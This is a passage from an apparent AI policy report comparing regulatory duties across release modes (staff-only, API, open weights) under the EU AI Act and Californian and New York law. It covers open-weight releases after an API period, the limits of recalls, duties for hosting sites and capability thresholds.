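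Setting duties by capability works well here, since the developer has the same duties whether the chatbot answers only questions about train times or questions about anything. Separate categories work worst, because the developer's contract is for restricted API access whatever the chatbot lets the public do, and the travel company can change what the public can do with a small edit to its software.

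For the mixed design to work, the developer would have to ask customers how open-ended their products are and who can use them. Most answers would require no action. But if a customer planned to give unvetted people access to a dangerous capability, the developer would first have to meet the duties for public release. Reviewing every product by hand would be slow, so the developer could ask these questions only for models above the capability threshold and use automated monitoring to find customers whose answers were wrong.

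### Weights published after an API period

Moonshot opened an API for Kimi K3.1 Pro and published the weights 12 days later. Under the AI Act, placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time, so Moonshot placed K3.1 Pro on the market when the API became available in the EU. Publishing the weights was a much bigger step in practice, but it didn't count as placing the model on the market again. SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires a transparency report for a new model or a substantially modified version, and weights that match the hosted model are arguably neither.

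The developer of a high-risk model still has duties under the AI Act during this period. Pistillo quotes the EU's code of practice, whose signatories promise to proceed with development, sale or use only if the systemic risks are acceptable. A careful company would therefore reassess a model before publishing its weights. This is the company's last chance to change its mind, but neither law clearly requires it to notify anyone or to wait.

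A better rule would impose duties each time a developer widens access, as well as at the first release. Before publishing weights, the developer would test fine-tuned versions of the model, as OpenAI proposed, and share the results with a regulator. OpenAI also suggested that the developer of a severely dangerous model could notify infrastructure providers or temporarily limit the model to an API, to create "both time and motivation" for better defences.

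The law could also set a minimum API period. As with the US government's review, 30 days would be enough for many tests but too short for most open-source maintainers to finish repairs. A longer period would give maintainers more time, but people who need to run the model on their own machines would have to wait longer.

Once a model's weights have been released, a recall can do little. Article 3 defines a recall as getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it, and a provider can do none of these to files on other people's computers. CEPS notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in 2025, but the model's weights remained available for download, including on Hugging Face.

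CEPS therefore proposes legal duties for sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people get these files. This would not remove copies elsewhere, but it would give regulators a company to deal with when the developer is beyond their reach. These sites host too many models to judge easily which are dangerous, so a regulator would have to tell them which to withhold.

### Duties that suit each release mode

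| Release mode | Duties that suit it | Who requires or proposes them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Regular risk summaries for a regulator | California |
| Staff only | Review before staff use; a wait before the model helps build its successor | OpenAI, for its own models; Amodei |
| Vetted-partner access | Access for regulators, with staff able to run their own tests | CEPS |
| Restricted API access | Checks on what customers offer the public | OpenAI did this for GPT-3 |
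| Open API and public interface | Transparency report by launch; restriction or recall on a regulator's order | California and New York; the AI Act |
| Open weights | Tests of modified versions and advance notice to infrastructure providers | OpenAI |
| Open weights | Duties for hosting sites | CEPS |

Some duties belong in more than one row. Regulators may need access to a staff-only model too, and California's transparency report is due for every kind of deployment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs, including model access and recall. He thinks the office lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

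Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that restricting a model's sale is one of the Act's strongest tools but has limits, because a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators spell out what else they could require, such as keeping a model off the internet until the developer has dealt with its safety problems. That would be more useful for a staff-only model, which has no sales to restrict.

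The mixed design handles the four cases best, but it depends on deciding which models are capable enough to need the duties. The amount of computing used in training is easy to define, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is a rough guide to capability, because as training methods improve, a dangerous model could eventually fall below a fixed threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

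Tests measure dangerous skills more directly than a computing threshold does, but they take time and can miss things. A law could apply the duties to any model that exceeds the threshold or scores high enough on a test of any one dangerous skill. If a hosted model later proves more capable than the tests suggested, a regulator can still add duties or order its withdrawal, but open weights have to be tested before release because copies can't be recalled.
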